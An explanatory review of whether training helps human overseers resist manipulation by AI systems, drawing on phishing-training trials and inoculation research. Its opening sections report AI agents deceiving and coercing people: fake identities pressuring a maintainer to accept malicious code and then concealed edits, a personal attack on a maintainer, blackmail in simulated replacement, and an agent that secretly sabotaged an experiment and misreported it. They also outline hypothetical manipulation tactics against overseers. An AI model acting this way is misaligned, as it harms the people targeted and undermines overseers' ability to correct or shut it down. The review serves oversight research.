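# Training human overseers to resist manipulation: evidence from phishing, inoculation and counterintelligence

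## Why would people who oversee AI systems need training against manipulation?

Human oversight of an AI system depends on people who can inspect what the system does, correct it and, if necessary, shut it down. An overseer is anyone who decides, or helps decide, whether the system keeps running, such as an engineer at an AI company or the manager who reads that engineer's reports. Overseers often have to ask the system questions and read its account of its own work, and some work with it all day. Training against manipulation aims to keep their judgement sound when the system, or anyone else, tries to manipulate them. Employers have long given similar training to office staff who receive fraudulent email, and intelligence services and armed forces give it to their own people.

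In July 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) tried to manipulate a real person who had the power to refuse it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a hard cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and submitted malicious code to a public open-source software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

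Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributed the behaviour mainly to persistence at a difficult task, which faulty instructions made harder in some runs. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

One refusal does not show how often people refuse, because by the usual 95 per cent standard, a single refusal in a single attempt fits any refusal rate between 2.5 and 100 per cent. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, and it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

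Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, investigated why the agent went ahead. Its written reasoning had described the maintainer as a simulated character, often for reasons that did not support this conclusion. The investigators replayed the episode in a simulation, adding more and more notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that the attack would harm someone real. When allowed to carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with 16 notes in place. Six of the seven models they compared frequently showed the same gap between answer and action, though for three of the six the gap was no longer clear when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. An overseer who asks a system whether an action would be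 wrong may therefore not learn much about whether the system will take it.

Models differ in how often they attack. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. More models went through with the attack in AISI's replays, possibly because those started when the agent was just about to submit the code.

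An AI system may also put pressure on someone who has already refused it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier real-world case in which a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

Both maintainers were deciding about a piece of code, not whether to switch the agent off. The concern that a system might try to influence a shutdown decision rests on an argument. If a system can make progress toward its goal only while it runs, avoiding shutdown is useful for that goal, whatever it is, even if nobody trained the system to value its own survival. If a person decides whether to shut the system down, and the system can communicate with that person, changing the person's mind is one way to keep running.

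This requires a system that keeps a goal from one situation to the next, can tell that a shutdown is coming, and has no stronger disposition to accept it. Developers try to train systems to accept shutdown. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 frequently attempted blackmail in simulations of its own replacement, though the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* noted that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. That result warrants some caution. In a passage of the Haiku 4.5 system card (Anthropic's published account of its tests) quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests.

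*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes hypothetical ways a misaligned system, one that pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users, could manipulate employees of the company that built it. The system could threaten an employee with compromising information or promise a reward. It could also convince an employee that it deserves moral consideration and that its restrictions are therefore wrong, making the employee a sincere ally. Or it could do useful work for months, then ask for a little more access and point to its record when someone hesitates. Any single request of that kind would look like ordinary help. According to the paper, the systems of 2025 were unlikely to be capable of advanced attacks, although models already matched human persuaders in some settings. The paper lists anti-manipulation training for staff as a possible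 safeguard and leaves testing it to future work.

### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly, as when a doctor explains the evidence for a treatment, or unfairly, as a swindler does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Social engineering is manipulating people into giving up information or access, instead of breaking a technical defence. The use of invented identities to press the maintainer to let code in is an example. An AI system that frightened an overseer out of shutting it down would also be manipulating them, but "social engineering" fits badly because the system wouldn't be seeking information or access.

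Definitions of manipulation vary. Dassanayake and colleagues treat it as a broad category that includes persuasion, deception, and incentives such as bribes and threats.

The boundary between fair persuasion and manipulation is not sharp, and the same words can fall on either side depending on what the listener knows. Suppose an overseer is considering a shutdown after an odd result and asks the system for its view. The system replies that the result has not recurred, that the last two alarms were false and that a restart would set work back two days. All of this is true, but the reply omits that a similar system once showed the same oddity shortly before a serious fault. A barrister also argues one side, but the court knows this and will hear the other. If the overseer also knows that the reply is one-sided, and can get the missing facts elsewhere, it is arguably fair. If the overseer takes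 it for a full account, it leaves a false impression, which Dassanayake and colleagues would call implicit deception. A course that teaches people to look for false statements would not help them notice the omission.

A less innocent case with the same structure occurred in one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the role of a research assistant, secretly disabled an experiment to which it had objected. It then told the simulated project lead in a summary that the run had completed successfully, and did not mention the change. The lead learned of it only through pointed questions about whether the run had used the approved files. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs, but this should not be taken as a general rate, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would bring out failures.

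### What it would mean for training to work

A course can change what people know without changing what they do, and it can change what they do this week without changing what they do next year. The possible outcomes form a rough ladder:

1. Knowing the tactics. The person can explain, for instance, why a manipulator invents a deadline.
2. Recognising them in a test. Given a mixed set of messages, the person can pick out the manipulative ones.
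3. Behaving differently in a simulation. The employer stages an attack without notice, and the person does not click, disclose or approve.
4. Behaving differently under real attack, by someone who wants to succeed.
5. Still doing so months later.
6. Doing so against new tactics, which the training did not include.

People can easily underestimate the differences between tests, staged attacks and real attacks. People taking a test know there is something to find, which they don't know on an ordinary working day. Someone who spots nine manipulative messages out of ten in a quiz may well miss the one that arrives between two meetings from what looks like a colleague's account. A staged attack is more realistic, but the people who stage it choose the message and stop short of doing damage. Real attacks are the hardest to learn from because they come irregularly, the successful ones may go unnoticed,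 and no experimenter decides at random who receives them.

Duration and novelty also apply to the other rungs of the ladder. Researchers can test after six months whether people still remember the tactics or whether they still avoid clicking, and the results may differ. A claim that an effect "lasted six months" therefore means little unless it specifies the effect.

The maintainer's refusal in July 2026 is valuable evidence of behaviour under a real attack, but it doesn't show whether training helps, because nobody compared maintainers who had taken a course with those who had not. Overseers would need training that works against real attacks, lasts, and carries over to unfamiliar approaches, because a system trying to influence them could wait until long after the course or use an approach it never covered.

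### How to read the size of an effect

Studies of training report their results in different units, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. In a hypothetical trial, an employer trains 1,000 staff, leaves another 1,000 untrained, and sends all of them the same simulated phishing message (a fraudulent message that poses as a trustworthy one). 200 of the untrained staff and 150 of the trained staff click on the link. Both groups also take a 20-question quiz on spotting such messages. The untrained staff average 12 correct answers and the trained staff 13, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average) of 4 in each group.

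| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 20% − 15% | 5 points |
| Relative reduction | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |
| Odds ratio | (150 ÷ 850) ÷ (200 ÷ 800) | 0.71 |
| Standardised difference (Cohen's d), on the quiz | (13 − 12) ÷ 4 | 0.25 |

The difference of five percentage points means that training stopped five in every hundred people from clicking, so the employer trained 20 people for each click it prevented. The relative reduction divides that difference by the starting level. It sounds more impressive, but it doesn't show how common the problem was. A fall from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent is also a reduction of 25 per cent, but it is only half a percentage point, and the employer would have to train 200 people to prevent one click.

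Odds are the number of people who click divided by the number who do not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. A value of 1 means no difference, and here a value below 1 favours the training. The odds ratio of 0.71 corresponds to 25 per cent fewer clicks, not 29 per cent. The gap between these two figures is small when clicking is rare and grows as clicking becomes more common.

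Researchers use Cohen's d for scores and ratings, which have no natural unit shared across studies. It is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects. If the quiz scores follow a normal bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that about 60 per cent of the trained staff score above the untrained average, compared with 50 per cent if the training had no effect. The employer cannot tell from d how many attacks the training will stop.

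None of these measures shows directly how much risk remains. In the invented trial, 15 per cent of the trained staff still clicked. If each person decides independently, an attacker who writes to ten trained people and needs only one to click succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 89 per cent for ten untrained people.

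## How much does phishing training change what employees do?

Phishing training offers the largest body of evidence on whether people can learn to resist manipulation at work, because employers can stage an attack on thousands of staff and count who falls for it. The training has two common forms. In an annual awareness course, employees complete online videos and quizzes, often because a regulator or insurer expects it. In embedded training, the employer sends a simulated phishing message, and anyone who falls for it immediately sees a web page explaining the mistake, on the theory that people learn best just after an error.

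Employers also use the simulated campaign to measure how employees behave. The employer chooses a lure (the message or pretext of the attack), such as a notice about a parking fine, and sends it without warning. Some employers count every click on the link as a failure. Others count only a "dangerous action", such as typing a password into the fake website, since some people click just to have a look. Many also count how many people report the message to the security team. These are all measures of behaviour in a simulation, one rung below behaviour under real attack on the ladder of outcomes in the previous section. To measure the effect of the training, the employer also needs a group that receives the same lures but no training, and few employers have one.

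### A trial with hospital staff in San Diego

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of 2023 phishing campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The campaigns covered 19,789 employees and used ten different lures. Each employee received one message a month and stayed in one of five randomly assigned groups of roughly 3,950 throughout. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a static page of general tips, an interactive question-and-answer exercise, or a version of one of these tailored to the lure they had clicked on. A further random split varied the order of the lures, so that a run of less convincing ones at the end could not be mistaken for learning.

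Averaged over the ten lures, just under 14 per cent of the control group and about 12 per cent of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjustment for the lure, the month and earlier failures, the odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower with training (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 per cent). But the hospital had to enrol about 59 people in training to prevent one click per campaign. If staff decide independently, an attacker who writes to ten of them and needs one click would succeed about 72 per cent of the time with trained staff and 77 per cent with untrained staff.

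The choice of lure made far more difference, as six of the ten lures show. The figures for trained staff are simple averages across the four training groups.

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
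| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login lure by two-thirds, but few people fell for that one anyway. It made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation lure, which nearly a third of people fell for. Resisting one lure also did little to predict whether someone would resist the next, and hundreds of people avoided seven lures and then fell for the last. In the first month 9.7 per cent of staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56 per cent (11,077 people) had clicked at least once.

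The hospital also required everyone to take an annual course from the training company KnowBe4 that heavily emphasized social engineering. Staff had joined on different dates, so in any given month some had just finished the course and others had finished it nearly a year earlier or were overdue. Recent finishers did not click less, though they should have if the course taught something that wears off. The odds of clicking fell very slightly with each 30 days since the course (an odds ratio of 0.998).

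This argument has a gap, because a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same flat line, and the hospital had no employees exempt from it to compare with. A permanent benefit seems unlikely, though, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, even quiz scores fell back to their old level within about five months.

Most employees read little or none of the embedded training. In 37 to 51 per cent of training sessions, depending on the format, the recorded time on the page was zero seconds, though browsers that block the timing script may account for some of these. Over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees reached the end and pressed the button to confirm it in only 24 per cent of sessions. First-time viewers finished about as rarely as people who had seen the training before, so fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason.

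Among staff given the interactive exercise, those who completed one had 19 per cent lower odds of later failing than those who gave up, which was the trial's most hopeful result. Among staff given static pages, however, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing.

The hospital assigned people to a training format at random, but they decided for themselves whether to finish, so the results don't establish that active learning works and reading does not. Someone who patiently answers every question about phishing on a busy ward might have clicked less anyway. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if finishing merely marked out careful people, those who finished the static page should have done better too. The argument has some merit, but the two formats don't select people equally. Finishing the static page took little more than scrolling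 down to a button, while the interactive exercise required an answer to every question, and a smaller share of people completed it. The apparent harm from completing several static pages also has a selection problem, because only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several.

Because employees were assigned at random, everyone given the interactive exercise can be fairly compared with everyone given the static page. Both groups failed about 12 per cent of the time. This doesn't rule out a benefit from finishing the exercise, because so few people finished that even a real 19 per cent improvement among them would barely change the average.

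### Hard and easy lures

The San Diego lures clearly differed in strength, but only the results showed which were strong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed the NIST Phish Scale to rate lures beforehand. A rater counts the cues that could give a message away, such as a suspicious web address or odd formatting, and judges how well its premise fits the recipient's working life. The fewer the cues and the closer the fit, the harder the message is to detect. A badly formatted fax notification would be easy to detect for people who never receive faxes, while a request with few cues to re-register a work phone would be hard to detect a week after the company changed its phone policy.

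In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) applied the scale in a trial with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. One group received lecture-style training, another received that training plus an interactive exercise, and a control group received neither.

| Group | Clicked | Reported the message |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Training only | 10.6% | 9.5% |
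| Training plus exercise | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Click rates did rise with the difficulty of the lure, with 7.0 per cent of people clicking on easy lures, 8.7 per cent on medium ones and 15.0 per cent on hard ones. A firm can therefore meet almost any target for its click rate by choosing easier lures.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than these numbers support. The company allowed a control group of only 462 people, so the control figures are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true effect of training could be anywhere from a decrease of about two percentage points in the click rate to an increase of three and a half. That range includes a benefit the size of San Diego's, but the trial makes it hard to believe that the benefit is large enough to justify relying on training.

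In Rozema and Davis's paper, the effect of training on clicks was nine to ten points more favourable on hard lures than on easy ones, as if training made people careless with obvious fakes and careful with good ones. They count this interaction as non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A real interaction would matter a great deal, because hard lures are the ones worth defending against. But with the control group split across three difficulty levels, a couple of dozen clicks could produce the pattern, and the San Diego figures show no clear sign of it.

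The same researchers had earlier found a larger effect. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster on about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis (2025) wrote that interactive training raised reporting by 37 per cent compared with the control group. In the later paper the corresponding rise is from 8.9 to 9.9 per cent, a relative increase of about 11 per cent. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the paper does not mention the poster and the poster gives no underlying rates. From a base of 9 per cent, a 37 per cent increase would mean only about three more people in a hundred reporting. The later paper deserves more weight because it has a larger sample and gives more detail.

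### Why earlier studies looked better

Early results for embedded training were favourable. Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed it in 2007, drawing on research about how people learn, and developed it into a system called PhishGuru. In laboratory studies where participants played an office worker, the training helped people recognise phishing, and they retained what they had learned for at least several days. In a 2008 field evaluation, people also fell for fewer simulated messages over time. But Ho and colleagues point out that this evaluation had no true control group, so weaker lures in the later rounds could have produced the same decline. Caputo and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2014 with three rounds of simulated phishing and found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff.

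*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial in which training seemed to do harm. Over 15 months, 14,733 people at a company of more than 56,000 each received eight simulated phishing messages. Half were assigned to see a training page whenever they performed a dangerous action, and half were not. The half with training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and performed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155. The difference in dangerous actions is about one per hundred messages sent, which is small but too large to put down to chance.

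A questionnaire afterwards suggested a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43 per cent agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. People who mistake training for protection may become less careful. This remains a guess, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. However, some employees in a later study also described the training page as a feature the IT department had built to protect them.

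That later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), came from the same group at ETH Zurich and tried to separate the effect of the training page's content from the effect of being caught. The researchers sent three simulated phishing messages over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some who entered their details on the fake website saw a training page immediately. Others received no lesson, only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group never learned that they had failed.

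Among people who fell for at least one message, 7.9 per cent of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7 per cent of those with the training page and 1.5 per cent of those with the warning email. These percentages represent only about ten, one and two people, respectively. The warning email did at least as well as the training page, and it did better on clicks. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the content adds little. Their design could not completely isolate the effect of the reminder, because the warning email also carried a threat involving a copy to the employee's manager.

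The two Zurich studies are easier to reconcile if the benefit comes from reminders. In the six-week study, the messages came at least two weeks apart, close enough for employees to stay on guard between them. In the 15-month study, most gaps were much longer, so alertness had time to fade. Lain and colleagues also suggest this explanation. It explains why the longer study found no benefit, but the apparent harm needs another explanation, such as the false sense of security.

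### Why knowing about phishing is not enough

Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, report much larger effects than these trials. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs* summarises one with an overall effect of d = 0.75. At that size, about 77 per cent of trained people would score above the average untrained person. The San Diego odds ratio converts to roughly d = 0.055 by a standard formula, less than a tenth of the meta-analysis's effect.

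Much of the gap comes from what the studies measured. In the Leiden sample, 48 studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions. Only 33 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on self-reports. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes the Leiden researchers' analysis of 69 studies as finding that attitudes and knowledge improve significantly, while "changes in behaviour can only be observed minimally". A single number that combines the two kinds of outcome describes neither very well. Schöni and colleagues (2025) found that personalised training raised people's "proficiency", but this favourable result needs the same care because their score combined detection ability, knowledge and security attitudes.

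Field experiments alone suggest that training has a smaller effect, but still some effect. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén) combined 48 papers and found that on average 21 per cent of people fell for a phishing message. Training, personalisation of the message and technical warnings were among the factors that influenced the rate. Some types of scam were orders of magnitude more successful than others.

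Even in laboratory studies that measure detection directly, participants are on the lookout, as they are in any announced test. Several of the 25 employees whom Lain and colleagues interviewed in their later study blamed their mistakes on work pressure and the volume of email. One said, "You just click: Next, next, next". The few who had read the training page had fallen for all three messages but said they already knew the rules on it, so teaching them the rules again would not address the cause of their mistakes.

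If inattention is the problem, training in attention might help more than training in rules. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a direct test of this idea. In 2017, Jensen and colleagues assigned 355 students, faculty and staff at a university to mindfulness training, additional training in rules, or no training. The mindfulness group fell for phishing less often than either of the other groups. The trial was small compared with those in San Diego and Zurich, and a single favourable result needs repeating before anyone builds a programme on it.

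Laboratory volunteers also give the training proper attention. In one early study they spent 15 minutes on it, far longer than the ten seconds an employee might spend on a page they want to close. Easy test lures also make training that teaches people to look for mistakes seem more effective than it is. Someone who practised on misspelled messages may do well on a test full of misspellings but learn little about spotting error-free messages on plausible subjects, which AI systems can now write in large numbers.

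### Did training fail, or only its delivery?

People who defend phishing training can accept all of these findings and still argue that the trials tested bad teaching, because an unread web page can't show whether education works. The argument is reasonable, and the San Diego design lends it some support. Only people who clicked ever saw the embedded training, so the average benefit of 1.7 points includes many people who had received no training. If the number of people who had clicked at least once grew evenly from month to month, about three in ten members of the trained groups would already have seen a training page when a typical later campaign arrived. The benefit among those people would then be five or six points. This rough estimate suggests that even a few seconds on the page, or just the shock of landing there, had some effect, though the gain would still be small against a lure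 that catches 30 per cent.

Results from compulsory training have so far been discouraging. The annual course in San Diego was compulsory, and having taken it recently made no difference. The training at the financial technology firm was also part of a required programme, and it did not lower the click rate. Lain and colleagues compared employees whose second failure triggered mandatory training with similar employees in the control group, and found no significant difference in who failed again. But with only about 21 people in one group and 40 in the other, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect. Employees may also complete compulsory training without paying attention to it.

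Making the material interactive made little or no difference in studies that assigned employees at random. In San Diego it made no visible difference on average, and in the financial technology firm the click rate with the exercise was only 0.2 percentage points lower than with training alone. The Swiss company offered a box of chocolates as a reward for correctly reporting a phishing message, but people reported no more than before. Delaying the lesson until the next morning, when staff might have more time, worked about as well as showing it immediately.

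Very different kinds of training remain untested. Ho and colleagues mention live instructors who respond to each person's misunderstandings, and concede that their data cannot rule out much better results from such methods. *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, a meta-analysis of 19 experimental studies with 23,146 participants, found substantial differences between interventions, so they shouldn't all be judged together as "training". A hospital with 20,000 employees could hardly afford a tutor for each of them, but an AI company with a few dozen people in a position to stop a system could, and it would have an easier time getting their attention. The phishing trials therefore don't show the most that training could do for overseers, though they do put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a large effect.

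Companies that sell phishing training have an obvious interest in whether it works. Proofpoint, whose platform delivered the embedded training in San Diego, points to early laboratory and field studies that suggested training and simulations were effective. Lain and colleagues observed that vendors credit their products with falling failure rates without reporting controlled experiments. A falling click rate by itself is weak evidence that training works. Suppose the hospital had sent its untrained control group the vacation lure in January and the Outlook lure in December. The group's click rate would have dropped from 31 per cent to under 2 per cent without anyone having learned anything. A vendor or security manager could publish such a result in good faith, but it is informative only when compared with results for people who received the same lures without the product.

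### Warnings and reports

The 15-month trial also tested two measures that require less of each employee, and both worked better than training. One was a warning displayed above the simulated phishing emails. The company randomly assigned a third of participants to see a short notice that the email looked suspicious, a third to see a longer notice that listed the reasons, and a third to see no warning. The group without a warning clicked 3,964 times, the group with the short notice 1,427 times and the group with the longer one 1,289 times. The short notice thus cut clicks by nearly two-thirds, and adding the reasons made no significant difference.

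Real warnings would probably have less effect, because the company put its notices only on simulated phishing. Every notice was correct, so staff may have learned to trust them completely. A real filter also flags honest messages, and people who see many false alarms tend to start ignoring them. The comparison still suggests that employees can act on a suspicion if something prompts it in time, and that the difficulty is becoming suspicious in the first place.

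The other measure was a button for reporting suspicious mail. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Reports came in steadily over the 15 months, and 68 per cent of them were correct, or 79 per cent if reporting ordinary spam counts as correct. More than 21,000 people had the button, but the workload was manageable because an automatic filter sorted most of the reports and left the IT department about one and a half messages a day to judge by hand. In the last five months, the reports also led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails.

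Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report the message, and one of them would very probably do so within five minutes. The security team could then remove it from everyone else's inbox, but somebody may click first. Rozema and Davis examined 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, and the first report came before the first click for only nine of them.

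If employees must each resist phishing alone, an attacker who writes to a hundred of them needs only one to be careless. When employees report what they notice, a single alert person may be enough for the defenders. This works only if someone other than the target sees the approach. When an attacker writes a message for one engineer, or an overseer talks privately with the system under review, only the person being persuaded could raise the alarm.

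## How does inoculation against persuasion work, and what have its experiments found?

A phishing message usually asks for one quick action, and someone who pauses for a minute will often notice the deception. An overseer may face a slower attack, in which an AI system argues over days or weeks that nobody should switch it off. Pausing doesn't help much if the argument still looks good afterwards. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied how to prepare people for such arguments, mainly through inoculation. Named by analogy with vaccination, this method exposes people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack, together with its refutation, so that they resist the full attack later.

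### Beliefs that nobody had challenged

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. They studied cultural truisms, their term for beliefs that almost everyone in a society shares and nobody questions, such as the belief that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind. McGuire expected these beliefs to be fragile despite their wide acceptance, because someone who has never heard a belief attacked has had no reason to prepare a defence and no practice in making one.

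The experiment had two sessions. In the first, students received a supportive treatment for some truisms, which gave them only arguments in favour. For other truisms they received the inoculation, which gave a few arguments against the truism and then refuted each one. They received no preparation for the rest. A few days later the students read strong attacks and rated how true they found the truisms on a 15-point scale. Their belief held up best for the truisms where they had received the inoculation. The supportive treatment protected their belief less. McGuire thought that people saw it as stating the obvious and had little reason to absorb it.

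An AI company could easily make the same mistake by giving a talk on why human control matters to engineers who already agree. Such a talk resembles the supportive treatment, and may leave them more confident but no better prepared for the first good counterargument they hear.

The 1961 report gave too little statistical detail to calculate the size of the effect. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment online with 679 students from three Dutch universities. They reused the original texts for the antibiotics truism and added a modern truism, that it is important to invest in education. Each student received the same kind of preparation for both truisms, and the attack followed two to seven days later. The average ratings on the 15-point scale were as follows.

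| Group | Belief after preparation | Belief after the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 13.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| Supportive essays | 13.4 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Inoculation | 12.9 | 11.5 | 1.4 |

Inoculation prevented more than a third of the loss seen in unprepared students, while the supportive essays prevented none of it. But the inoculated students still lost 1.4 points after reading a single essay of about 800 words. The final level matters more than the size of the fall for protecting a belief, and they finished only 0.6 points above the unprepared group because they also started slightly lower. They may have started lower because they had just read arguments against their own belief.

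The result also varied by topic. On education, inoculated students lost 1.7 points and unprepared students lost 3.0. On antibiotics, the losses were 1.1 and 1.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the 60-year-old texts on antibiotics may have lost some credibility. They conservatively estimate that the effect of inoculation, compared with no preparation, was about twice as large in the original experiment as in the replication.

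A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, who was later one of Fransen's co-authors, found similar figures across other inoculation experiments. Compared with no treatment, inoculation had an effect of about d = 0.43, which would put about 67 per cent of inoculated people above the average untreated person in resistance. Compared with supportive messages, the effect was about 0.22, or 59 per cent. The comparison with supportive messages is the better test of the theory, because reading anything about a topic gives people something to say about it, whether or not it includes a weakened attack. Fransen and colleagues point out that just half of the studies in the meta-analysis made this comparison. In their own replication, the advantage over supportive essays was larger, at roughly d = 0.5.

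On the ladder of outcomes described earlier, belief after an attack falls between recognising tactics in a test and behaving differently in a simulation. It ranks above recognition because the person has read the whole attack and may have been persuaded by it. But nothing depends on the answer and participants know they are in a study, so it ranks below behaviour in a simulation.

The best-known attempt to change behaviour through inoculation was DARE, an American school programme that set out to "inoculate" young people against peer pressure to take drugs. Steven West and Keri O'Neal combined evaluations of it in 2004 and found an effect on drug use close to zero. DARE included much besides inoculation, so its failure doesn't refute McGuire, but it does show that a programme with a plausible theory can have little effect on what people do.

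Overseers may also hold truisms. Many engineers probably take it for granted that a company may switch off its own model whenever it has doubts, and few have had to defend the idea. A system that argued for its own moral claims, as in Dassanayake and colleagues' scenario, would be attacking that belief. On McGuire's account, an employee who first meets the argument in a conversation with the system is poorly prepared to answer it. Someone who has already read a short version of it with the best replies should do better.

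However, inoculation protects false beliefs as well as true ones. The Dutch students read attacks that the researchers had written for the experiment and later disowned, but an overseer may hear a sound reason to leave a system running and should be able to accept it.

### Threat and refutation

Inoculation has two parts, threat and refutation. In this theory, threat means noticing that a belief one took for granted is open to attack. A trainer can create it with an explicit warning, or it can arise without one when someone meets an unexpected objection. The refutation answers the objection and so shows that an answer exists.

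McGuire thought that inoculation needed both an objection and an answer to it. People who meet an objection without an answer may be persuaded by it, while those who receive only reassurance have no reason to prepare. With both, they feel slightly unsettled, see how a defence can work, and begin to look for further arguments for the belief. When the full attack arrives, they have some replies ready and more reason to think that the remaining points have answers too.

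The finding that inoculation reduces persuasion is firmer than this explanation of it, which fits some of the evidence poorly. If resistance comes largely from practice in refuting arguments, people who write their own refutations should resist better than people who read someone else's. In a 1961 experiment, students who wrote refutations resisted about as well on average as students who read them, which is why Fransen and colleagues used reading alone. Banas and Rains also did not find more resistance in studies with more threat. This is only weak evidence against the role of threat, which is hard to measure because researchers usually ask people how threatened they felt.

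### Warnings, knowledge of tactics and inoculation

Three other ways of preparing people resemble McGuire's method, and training courses often mix them. Suppose a company expects a system facing shutdown to argue that the last two alarms were false, so this one must be too.

The simplest preparation is forewarning, or telling overseers in advance that the system may try to talk them out of a shutdown, without going into its arguments. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn examined forewarning in two meta-analyses in 2003. In the one on attitudes after the message, people who had been warned had moved less on average than people who had not. In the one on attitudes between the warning and the message, a warning sometimes moved people towards the position they expected to hear, particularly on subjects that mattered little to them. This is likely because it is less embarrassing to have half agreed all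 along than to be persuaded. A warning therefore seems most useful to people who care about the question and have time to think of objections.

A company could also teach overseers about persuasion itself. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described how people build up persuasion knowledge over a lifetime, meaning their understanding of what persuaders want and how they try to get it. When people recognise a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. A customer who knows that shop assistants flatter people to sell coats hears a compliment in a shop differently from one at a party. Similarly, an overseer who knows that a run of harmless events can be used to excuse a dangerous one may become more careful when the system mentions the false alarms. Such knowledge helps only if people remember it at the right moment, as the Swiss phishing interviews suggested.

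With McGuire's own method, inoculation against specific arguments, the company would show overseers a short version of the false-alarm argument and explain that two false alarms may be little evidence about a third alarm with a different cause. The company would have to guess the argument beforehand, which may be hard with a system that can quickly produce many different arguments.

Inoculation against techniques is meant to avoid this problem. It uses an example from an unrelated subject to teach people a general pattern, such as the false choice between two options, and relies on them to recognise the pattern elsewhere. Most recent work on misinformation takes this approach, under the name "prebunking".

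Fransen and colleagues doubt that teaching people about manipulation techniques can replace McGuire's original treatment. His treatment made people think about reasons for a belief they held, which strengthened the belief. A lesson on techniques doesn't strengthen any particular belief. It relies on people noticing that a message is manipulative, and they may notice and still be influenced. For example, someone can see that a holiday advertisement is playing on their loneliness and still book the holiday.

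Supporters of the technique approach reply that in laboratory studies, people who can identify a technique also tend to rate messages that use it as less reliable. This is relevant, but a reliability rating, like identifying a technique, is a judgement about the message, and it doesn't show what the person believes or decides after seeing it.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini, William Rice and Sherman Serna tested training against a single technique, the appeal to authority in advertising. Some advertisements quote real experts on subjects they know. Others rely on a celebrity with no relevant knowledge, or on a model dressed as a professional.

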